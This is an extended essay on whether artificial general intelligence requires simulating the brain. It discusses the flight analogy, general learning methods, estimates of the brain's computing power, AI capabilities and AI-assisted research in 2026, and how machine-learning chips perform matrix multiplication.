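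Basic aerodynamics explains why. In steady, level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so the power an aircraft needs per kilogram is:

P/m = g v / (η × L/D)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *v* the speed, *η* the efficiency of the propeller and *L/D* the aircraft's ratio of lift to drag. At 13 metres a second, with *η* = 0.75 and *L/D* = 8, an aircraft needs about 21 watts per kilogram. If worse wings halve *L/D* to 4, it needs about 42. An engine with twice the power for the same weight can therefore make up for wings that halve *L/D*.

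As engines improve, more aircraft designs become good enough to fly, so people find one sooner. Bad designs can still fail, as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have even with an engine 100 times stronger. Kokotajlo suggests that for AI, the size of a network and the length of its training correspond to engine power.

#### Where the analogy can fail

AI has no equation like the one for flight. An aircraft has to stay up and go where the pilot steers it, and anyone can see whether it does. General intelligence is a wide range of abilities, and nobody can calculate how much of it a network of a given size and training time will have. The closest substitute is measured trends linking computing power to how well a network predicts text, which is not the same as intelligence. Kokotajlo admits giving no argument that size and training time are the right variables.

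Flight may also have been easier to achieve than intelligence. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved it separately, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved only once. Kokotajlo calls the precedent "weak evidence" that AI will follow the same course, and would like to see a study of other cases in which people tried to build something nature already had. That seems right, but the argument about the brain's complexity is stronger because it doesn't depend on flight being typical.

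Sceptics can still use facts about the brain, but Kokotajlo thinks they have to show that powerful AI needs whichever property they pick, and that researchers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. The best candidate is how little data people need to learn. Someone who runs a company or leads an army gets few chances to practise, so a slow learner would make serious mistakes, and its skills would be out of date before it had mastered them. Larger networks do learn from less data, but perhaps the improvement is too small. Kokotajlo considers this a good argument but doesn't accept it, because someone in 1895 could have made a similar one about aeroplanes. Birds use far less energy than aeroplanes, which turned out not to matter, and inventors solved the problem of steering, which did. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned a set of Atari video games from two hours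 of play each and beat the typical score of human testers, so artificial networks can learn from little data, at least in simple games.

In a 2015 blog post comparing brains with artificial networks, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers agrees that AI doesn't need to reproduce every detail of the brain, but asks which details it does need. The aeroplane analogy doesn't settle this. Aeroplanes kept wings but dropped feathers and flapping, and their inventors learned which parts to keep through failed attempts.

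### One learning method for everything

Learning is the most obvious feature of the brain for a shortcut to keep. Byrnes's argument against emulation depends on the brain having one general learning method that engineers could match.

The usual evidence is the experiments that impressed Andrew Ng. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on newborn ferrets. They removed some of the brain areas that nerve fibres from the eyes normally connect to, and cut off the normal input to the brain's relay station for sound. Fibres from the eyes then grew into that relay station, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes as it developed. Many of its cells came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

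The group also tested what the animals experienced. They rewired one side of each ferret's brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they saw a light and another when they heard a sound. Then they flashed lights where only the rewired side could detect them. The ferrets went to the spout for lights, so they seem to have seen the flashes rather than heard them, though their vision on that side was less sharp than normal.

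Human brains can adapt in similar ways. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes partly in what would normally be visual cortex.

The universal learning hypothesis extends these findings to the whole brain. Its supporters say that evolution provides a rough initial layout, a reward system, a few simple built-in circuits and the machinery for learning, and that the brain learns everything else, from recognising faces to doing algebra. Such a "universal learning machine" becomes a visual system if it receives images and a speech recogniser if it receives speech. The rival view is that evolution built specialised mental tools and that learning only adjusts them.

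Computer experiments offer some support for the hypothesis and suggest that more than one method can work. Several quite different learning algorithms, trained on photographs, have developed line detectors like those in the visual cortex. At least for early vision, the result depends more on the data than on the exact method.

Other evidence suggests that the cortex is less uniform than this. Dettmers notes that the brain has many hundreds of neuron types, and that neuroscientists can often recognise a region by its cell types and their arrangement. Some of these circuits recur in species whose last common ancestor lived hundreds of millions of years ago, which suggests that evolution has kept them for particular jobs. Dettmers compares the brain to 10,000 different network designs, carefully combined, and doubts that one simple design could replace them. The specialised regions also lie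 in almost the same places in everybody's brain. Slight specialisation would explain why the ferrets could see with their rewired cortex, but not very well.

The ferret experiments also involved only the senses. They show that cortex built for one sense can learn another, but not whether the same method could learn to plan or to reason. Ferrets don't learn algebra, however good their learning method is, so brain size, the initial layout or something else must make a large difference.

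Still, a shortcut could work even if the cortex isn't uniform. It needs a general method that is good enough, and training might then produce any useful specialised parts. The experiments make this more plausible but don't prove it.

### The bitter lesson

The history of AI offers more direct evidence about general methods. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge "by a large margin".

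Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computing. During a typical research project the available computing power hardly changes, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add expert knowledge. Over longer periods computing becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use the extra power overtake the others.

Chess is the clearest example of a shortcut. Many researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search on special hardware. A position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by 35. Standard ways of skipping hopeless lines of play can reduce that to about √35, or 6. A computer 36 times as fast can therefore look about two moves further ahead in the same time, without any added chess knowledge.

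According to Sutton, the same thing happened about 20 years later in Go, this time with programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Networks that learned from huge sets of recordings then beat the statistical methods. In vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton names only two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning.

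Sutton overstates the case a little. The engineers who built the 1997 chess program had help from grandmasters, and vision networks still use layers of local pattern detectors, an idea researchers borrowed from the visual cortex. Some built-in knowledge survived because it helped the networks learn. All four examples also had a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence correctly, but much of the work people do has no such measure.

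The lesson links shortcuts to hardware, since a learning system with more computing power can be larger or train for longer, which usually makes it more capable. Cheaper computing helps brain simulation less, because data is the scarcer resource there.

Sutton's argument also counts against some shortcuts, because he warns against building in "how we think we think", which many brain-inspired designs try to do. If Sutton is right, the best thing to borrow from the brain is its way of learning rather than what it has learned.

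### The computing in a human lifetime

If computing power matters this much, it would help to know how much is enough. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered several ways to estimate this.

Carlsmith relies most on a method that counts what the brain's parts do. In a simple version, 10¹⁴ synapses each pass on about one spike a second, and a computer needs about 10 operations to handle each spike, which gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough. The 10¹⁵ estimate is lower than the 3 × 10¹⁶ or more for the simulations described earlier, partly because it counts work at a synapse only when a spike arrives.

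Another method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations per second than that. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

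AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* found other published estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS. For the three levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered most plausible, the estimates were 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOPS. These are higher because they are for emulating the brain.

Dettmers disagrees with the lower estimates even for AI that doesn't copy a brain. Because neurons' branches can produce small spikes of their own, Dettmers treats each neuron as a small image-recognition network and arrives at 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Dettmers calls this a lower bound because it leaves out proteins and genes. But almost all of the estimate comes from the cerebellum, while Dettmers assigns almost all the important functions to the cerebrum. The physical limit is also only about six times higher than the estimate, so the brain would have to be extremely efficient for all those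 operations to be necessary.

#### From a second to a lifetime

A person takes about 30 years to grow up, which is roughly 10⁹ seconds. Multiplying by Carlsmith's central figure gives the number of operations a brain performs on the way to adulthood:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

AI companies passed this total years ago. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the most of any notable AI model for which the research group Epoch AI has estimated training computation, according to Our World in Data. By Carlsmith's central figure, that is 940 lifetimes, or 30,000 years of thinking.

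| Estimate for the brain | FLOP/s | FLOP in 10⁹ seconds | GPT-6 Astra's training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹³ | 10²² | 94,000 times as much |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 940 times as much |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 9 times as much |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, lowest of three | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ | About the same |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | About a thousandth |

Many of the training figures are uncertain. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch's most speculative estimates could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. But even if GPT-6 Astra's true total were 31 times smaller than estimated, it would still be about 30 times the central lifetime figure. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so there may be larger runs. Very large training runs are also becoming more common. Epoch AI dates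 the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027.

Dettmers used the high estimate to argue that runaway progress in AI was unlikely this century. The growth of computing has made that forecast doubtful even if the estimate is right. Epoch AI reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in less than five years, although shortages of money or electricity could slow this growth. Epoch also lists a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, with computing power equivalent to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so the site has a peak speed of about 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second, two-thirds of what Dettmers thinks a brain needs. Dettmers would reply that chips rarely reach their peak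 speed because they have to wait for data.

### Why passing the figure was not enough

The largest training runs had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by 2022 without producing AGI. Carlsmith had warned that this could happen, because a computer also needs the right software, which may be very hard to create. The lifetime figure also counts only from birth, when the brain already has a layout and instincts that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. An artificial network normally starts with random weights.

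Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, considered the lifetime figure in an influential 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. She assumed that computers would need about 1,000 times as much computing as a brain to learn the same things, which raised the total to about 10²⁷ FLOP. She still gave this approach a weight of only 5%, reasoning that if so little computing were enough, a company would probably have built transformative AI already. DeepMind had used 10²³ FLOP in 2019 to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, and companies could have afforded 10 to 1,000 times more.

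Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, explains the failure differently by assuming, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on an undiscovered learning algorithm fundamentally unlike today's networks. Byrnes does not fully believe this assumption. If it is true, companies could not have used the algorithm, however much computing they had, so their failure is not evidence of how much computing the algorithm needs.

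Byrnes also rejects Cotra's factor of 1,000. She based it partly on the fact that many networks need far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, but a brain-like algorithm should learn about as quickly as a brain. Her other reason was that human inventions tend to use more energy than their natural counterparts. Byrnes says this counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's figure is already in computer operations. Byrnes expects the true factor to be well below 1, since running an algorithm directly takes much less computation than simulating the neurons that run it. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator.

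If all this is right, AGI could arrive suddenly. Byrnes considers it plausible, meaning at least 25% likely, that companies could train transformative AI for under $10 million within ten years of discovering the algorithm. They would spend much of that time adapting software and chips, because engineers designed the existing ones for a different kind of network.

If networks are merely inefficient learners, they should keep improving as companies spend more on training, but if they lack an essential algorithm, they should stall at some point regardless of spending. Progress up to 2026 fits the first explanation better. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a look back at Cotra's report, finds that events have supported most of her assumptions against her critics. But her main forecast, which put AGI around the 2050s, now looks too late. GPT-6 Astra's training run came within 6% of 10²⁷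 FLOP, the adjusted lifetime figure, which she had trusted little. The close match is partly luck, since her estimate covered a wide range.

Byrnes's algorithm may still exist. People learn from far less data than language models do, so some more efficient way of learning must be possible. If networks reach AGI without Byrnes's algorithm, the algorithm would be a second, more efficient shortcut.

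### How many routes is "many"?

These arguments support the claims that AGI doesn't require copying a brain and that there are many ways to build it. Critics of brain simulation tend to conflate the two.

Kokotajlo's argument supports the first claim well because it removes the main reason to think that a machine would need the brain's complexity. But it doesn't show how many simpler designs would work. Nobody knew that aeroplanes, helicopters and airships would all fly until people had built them.

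The second claim depends on what counts as a separate route. There are many algorithms and network designs, and the line detectors suggest that different ones can learn the same thing. But Sutton names only two general methods, search and learning, and today's most successful systems combine them. If large networks turned out to have a basic flaw, most of the routes companies are now pursuing would fail together.

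The chance that at least one route leads to AGI depends heavily on whether the routes succeed or fail independently. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five depend on the same assumption and fail whenever it is false, the chance could be as low as 30%.

The route Byrnes describes is probably the most independent alternative to today's networks, because a different learning algorithm could work even if they stalled. Another route, which would take more computation, is to repeat evolution inside a computer by breeding networks over many generations. Together with today's networks, that makes perhaps three routes that could fail for different reasons, though nobody has shown that either alternative would work. "Several possible routes" is therefore more accurate than "many".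 But if any one of them succeeds, brain simulation becomes unnecessary for AGI.

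## How far have the shortcuts got?

Leading AI systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 combine several shortcuts, each of which replaces something that brains or people do with something that suits computers better. None of these systems simulates neurons.

### The shortcuts in use

Brains learn by changing their synapses, under rules that neuroscientists only partly understand. Artificial networks use gradient descent instead. A program measures the network's error *L* on some examples, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

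w_new = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error for that weight, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a unit has inputs 1.0 and 0.5 and weights 0.8 and −0.4, so it outputs 0.6 when the right answer is 1.0. If *L* is half the squared error, the slopes are −0.4 and −0.2. With η = 0.1, the weights become 0.84 and −0.38, and the output rises to 0.65.

In a network with many layers, a method called backpropagation finds the slopes by passing the error backwards from the output. Brains almost certainly don't learn this way, because it requires precise error signals to travel back through connections of the same strengths, and all the layers to update in step. Researchers have designed learning rules that real neurons could follow more easily, but so far these work less well in large networks. Copying the brain here would handicap a computer, which doesn't have to learn from noisy,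 local signals as a neuron does.

Training on text replaces much of a lifetime's experience. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its error is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is 50% and 4.6 when *p* is 1%. A model that has learned some physics can predict a physics textbook more easily, so the model learns part of what took people centuries to discover.

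Predicting text teaches a model what people would write, which may be wrong. Companies therefore add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed attempts less likely. People also learn from consequences, but in ordinary life these can take months to appear and can be hard to interpret.

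A model can also use more computation while answering by writing out intermediate steps, checking them and trying again. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. The cost of the whole test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model needed fewer moves with more reasoning.

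### What the systems can do

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as a set of unfamiliar games in which the model sees only a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of permitted actions. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number taken by people new to the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

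Scores rose very fast in 2026. The latest results in the table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
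| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The software around a model, called a harness, can make a large difference to its score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9% to OpenAI's harness. That is only partly fair, because the harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, as a human player would, but didn't tell it the rules of any game.

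Zeng and colleagues' own harness gives a model more help by making it write down each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. On the public set of games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13% to 95% without changing the model's weights. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra had learned to do much of what a harness had previously made models do. According to ARC Prize, it was turning games into logical rules and inventing its own shorthand for planning.

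Scores also rose on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. ProPakistani (2026) gives the record in June as 161, held by Claude Fable 5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra later reached 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. The record therefore rose 13 points in five months, whereas Epoch AI had put the usual pace since late 2024 at about 14 points a year. Bogaart and colleagues warn that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point.

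The largest gains are in mathematics. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) gives its successor's score as 88%. AI has also solved open problems. It proved the Riemann hypothesis and showed that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of the Yang–Mills proof.

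Ordinary office work has proved harder in some ways. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and that none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee. The writer Ethan Mollick, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". The phrase fits a system that can do original mathematics but still fall short on a routine report. Reinforcement learning is probably one reason for the unevenness, because a program can check a proof much more easily than it can judge whether a report is useful.

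### AI agents doing AI research

AI companies also use their models as agents that write code, run experiments and help build the next models. This replaces some of the human work behind each new generation.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and planning made up very little of the agents' work.

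A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often agents succeed alone. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increases may not be due only to better models. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

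These numbers don't translate directly into faster progress. If agents do a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the overall speedup is:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half the work is done ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, research would go only twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate and the computing power for experiments to become the bottlenecks.

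Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October the company reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, not for AI that redesigns itself alone.

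*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) objects that the benchmarks behind much of the excitement cover narrow tasks with easily checked results. Deciding which question is worth a year of work is not that kind of task. OpenAI's finding that agents do little planning supports this objection. Agents clearly speed up parts of AI research, but no company has shown that they can run the whole process.

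### What brain science contributed

Machine learning has borrowed important ideas from the study of brains and animals. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle in one small part of the view. Other cells respond to such an edge anywhere in a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with layers modelled on both types of cell in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten digits in 1989.

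These convolutional networks apply the same small detector across the whole image. A 5-by-5-pixel detector for black-and-white pictures needs 25 weights however large the picture is, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 1,000-by-1,000 picture needs a million. The engineers kept the useful principle without copying the biology, since real neurons can't share weights like this.

Temporal-difference learning grew partly out of psychologists' work on how animals learn to expect rewards. It estimates the future reward *V* from each situation *s*, and corrects the estimate when the next situation *s′* turns out better or worse than expected:

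V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here *r* is the reward received on the way to *s′*, *γ* reduces the value of later rewards, and *α* sets how fast the estimate changes. If a light comes before juice worth 1, and the learner expects nothing at first, the error in brackets is 1. With α = 0.1, the light's value rises to 0.1, and repetition moves it towards 1.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used the algorithm to help explain the brain, showing that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this error. The neurons fire strongly for unexpected juice, but once the monkey has learned that a light signals juice, they respond to the light instead. If the juice then fails to come, their firing drops.

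Both ideas came from experiments and theory, without anyone simulating a brain. Neuroscience has had less influence on language models, whose usual design, the transformer, came from research on machine translation.

#### What may still be missing

Some researchers think AI developers can learn more from the brain. Byrnes's main candidate is how the brain plans with a model of the world, which people update throughout their lives. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, suggests that innate rewards such as curiosity and social approval help people learn more from each experience.

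*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* says the most useful work comes from researchers who combine neuroscience with psychology and knowledge of algorithms, and don't try to explain every spike. Some AI already works partly as Byrnes describes. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, learned a model of the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then learned to find diamonds by practising inside that model, without playing the actual game during training. Nobody has yet shown that this works for something as broad as ordinary human life.

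### The objection from data

A 12-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words. Qwen 3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 300,000 times as much language. If intelligence means learning quickly from little experience, the shortcuts behind today's models may not have produced it.

One reply is that people learn many tasks quickly because they already know a lot. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game to hide the cues that human players rely on, for example by disguising ladders and monsters so that players couldn't recognise them. With the main visual cues hidden, players took more than 20 minutes to finish the game, up from less than two. A trained language model can also pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, so comparing an adult with an untrained network exaggerates the gap.

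Another reply is that children take in a lot of data through their eyes. The eyes send the brain perhaps 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 200 million seconds a child has been awake by the age of 12. At about 4 bits of information per token, 40 trillion tokens contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, a fifteenth as many. But Byrnes points out that deafblind people and people born blind are about as intelligent as everyone else. This is strong evidence that the quantity of sensory data doesn't explain how people learn so much.

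Size may explain some of the difference, since the brain has more synapses than most networks have weights. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, describe a program that beat people at Atari games with as little practice as EfficientZero had, partly because its network was larger. For language models, though, size can't compensate for everything. A formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 predicts a model's error from its number of weights *N* and training tokens *D*:

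L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The last term depends only on data, so it remains even if *N* is infinite. With Epoch AI's later estimates of B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, this term is about 0.03 for 15 trillion tokens but 2.5 for 100 million. A model that much worse at prediction would barely be usable. The formula describes networks that start with random weights and usually see each text once, and 100 million tokens is far below the range it was meant for. Still, the formula suggests that simply enlarging a language model wouldn't let it learn from as few words as a child does.

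Byrnes proposes a fairer test of the learning method, in which an AI gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, then 30 hours of driving practice. Byrnes says no known general algorithm would learn to drive competently from this training. Defenders of current methods reply that existing techniques might manage it with a much larger network, one too large for a car's computer. Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes's argument is stronger for now, because the defenders also accept that some algorithms are missing.

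But inefficient learning may matter little to the economy, because a company can train a model once and run millions of copies, whereas every person has to learn a profession from the beginning. It matters most in work that leaves few records or changes faster than companies can retrain their models.

### Learning on the job

The weights of most language models stop changing when training ends. The models can learn from the text of a conversation, but they don't carry what they learned into the next one unless other software saves it for them to reread.

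The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that better memory can help a great deal. On the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 percentage points higher when it could also keep its reasoning. But a game is short, and remembering its details is different from becoming a better lawyer over five years. Companies can update a model by retraining it, but this is slower and less personal than learning from each day's work.

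This is a serious objection to calling today's models AGI, but a poor argument for brain simulation. CerebroSim can't learn at all because its synapses are fixed, and AI developers can use any method of continual learning that works, whether or not brains use it.

### Does the shortcut run through brains?

Language models are trained on text that people wrote, so a defender of brain simulation could say that AI companies have copied the brain by learning from its output rather than its wiring.

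AI learns by predicting text, such as physics textbooks, that exists only because of centuries of human thought. Companies can obtain this text without measuring a single neuron, so AI's dependence on it gives them no reason to scan brains as well.

Models can also go beyond what people have written. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic's AI produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A human proof had existed since the 1990s, so the AI's achievement, though great, was to translate and complete existing work. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, describes a research system, built on an unreleased Anthropic model, that took three days to prove a quantum conjecture from 2008 for which no human proof existed.

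A model may be able to learn some of what it needs without human text. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained a network on grids of cells that changed according to random rules, then on language. It learned language up to 1.6 times as fast as a network that hadn't been trained on the grids. The grids seem to have taught it to look for hidden rules, but it still needed human writing to learn what words mean.

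### When will AGI arrive?

Estimates of how far away AGI is range from "already here" to many decades, partly because people mean different things by AGI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman say it has arrived. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would be a narrower achievement than AGI. The 2026 memo on brain emulation puts AGI five to ten years away. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks it isn't close, because nobody knows how to make AI learn as efficiently as people do.

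Byrnes starts from the same gap but reaches an almost opposite conclusion about the risk. If the brain uses a much better algorithm, someone could discover it, and Byrnes guesses that human-level AI might then need only a single gaming GPU, even for training. The missing algorithm makes it harder to predict when human-level AI will arrive, but doesn't necessarily delay it.

Surveys are also sensitive to wording. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the future of their field. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart. The survey also predates all the systems described here, so it is better evidence of how uncertain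 such forecasts are than of when AGI will arrive.

### Is simulation still necessary?

Progress in 2026 has made it very hard to argue that advanced reasoning requires simulated neurons. Systems without simulated neurons have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and have learned unfamiliar games efficiently. A defender of simulation now has to name an ability that AGI needs and that these systems will continue to lack.

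Learning efficiently and continuously is the best candidate. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that does every office job well could fail that definition because of the data gap, but it would meet a definition based on the work itself.

If current methods stall for lack of a better way to learn, researchers could still find one without simulating a brain. They could discover the algorithm through mathematics or by studying how animals learn, as they did with temporal-difference learning. Simulation would be necessary only if the missing ability depended on details of living cells that nobody could express as a simpler algorithm. No evidence so far points to such an ability, but researchers can't rule one out while AI still falls short of an ordinary employee.

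## Why do machine-learning chips speed up some routes and not others?

GPUs and other machine-learning chips are very fast at multiplying large grids of numbers, and training a neural network consists almost entirely of such multiplications. A brain simulation spends much of its time looking up synapses in memory and passing short messages between processors, which these chips do much less well.

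### A layer is a matrix multiplication

A layer of a neural network is a set of units that all receive the same inputs. Suppose a layer has two units, one with weights 0.8 and −0.4 and the other with weights 0.2 and 1.0. For the inputs 1.0 and 0.5, their totals are 0.6 and 0.7. For a second example, with inputs 0.5 and 1.0, the totals are 0.0 and 1.1. In matrix form, the whole calculation is:

Y = W X

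Each row of *W* holds one unit's weights, each column of *X* holds one example's inputs, and each entry of *Y* is one unit's total for one example.

No entry of *Y* depends on any other, so a chip can calculate thousands of them at once. The calculation also uses each number many times, because every weight applies to every example and every input goes to every unit. With 4,096 each of units, inputs and examples, each number is used in 4,096 multiplications, but a chip can fetch it from memory once and reuse it.

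Training also relies on matrix multiplication. Let *E* be a matrix that shows how the network's error changes with each entry of *Y*. Backpropagation computes E Xᵀ to correct the weights and Wᵀ E to pass the error back to the previous layer (ᵀ means swapping rows and columns). Training a layer therefore takes three matrix multiplications instead of one. Each takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token, so training takes about six operations per weight per token. Patel and Singh (2026) use this rule in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* to estimate that Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens.

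A conventional processor, or CPU, has relatively few powerful cores, each with elaborate circuits for predicting what a program will do next and keeping the data it will probably need nearby. A GPU uses most of that chip area for arithmetic. Its thousands of simple units work in groups, with every unit in a group carrying out the same instruction on different numbers. Engineers designed GPUs this way for graphics, where a computer applies the same rules to millions of pixels, but the design also suits matrix multiplication, which is just as repetitive.

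### Circuits for matrices

Chip designers later built circuits that only multiply matrices. Nvidia's GPUs contain many small ones, called Tensor Cores, while Google's first TPU had a single large one. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the TPU's design and reports its measured performance. The project began in 2013, when Google calculated that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. Google had the chip running in its data centres within 15 months. The chip only ran trained networks, and Google continued to train them on GPUs.

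The TPU's main component was a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, 65,536 in all. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) explains how numbers move through such a grid. First the chip loads one weight into each multiplier, so that each column holds the weights of one unit. The top multiplier in the first column multiplies the first input by its weight and passes the result to the multiplier below, which multiplies the second input by its own weight, adds the two results, and passes the sum down. After 256 ticks of the chip's clock, the unit's total comes out at the bottom. The second column receives the same inputs one tick later and calculates the next unit's total.

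Engineers call this a systolic array because data pulses through it as blood does through the body. Numbers pass directly between neighbouring units instead of returning to memory, which saves a lot of energy. In the older chips that Patel and Singh use for comparison, fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation took only a few picojoules. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes Nvidia's circuits as a variation on the same design. The main difference is that the TPU keeps one matrix in place while any number of inputs stream past it.

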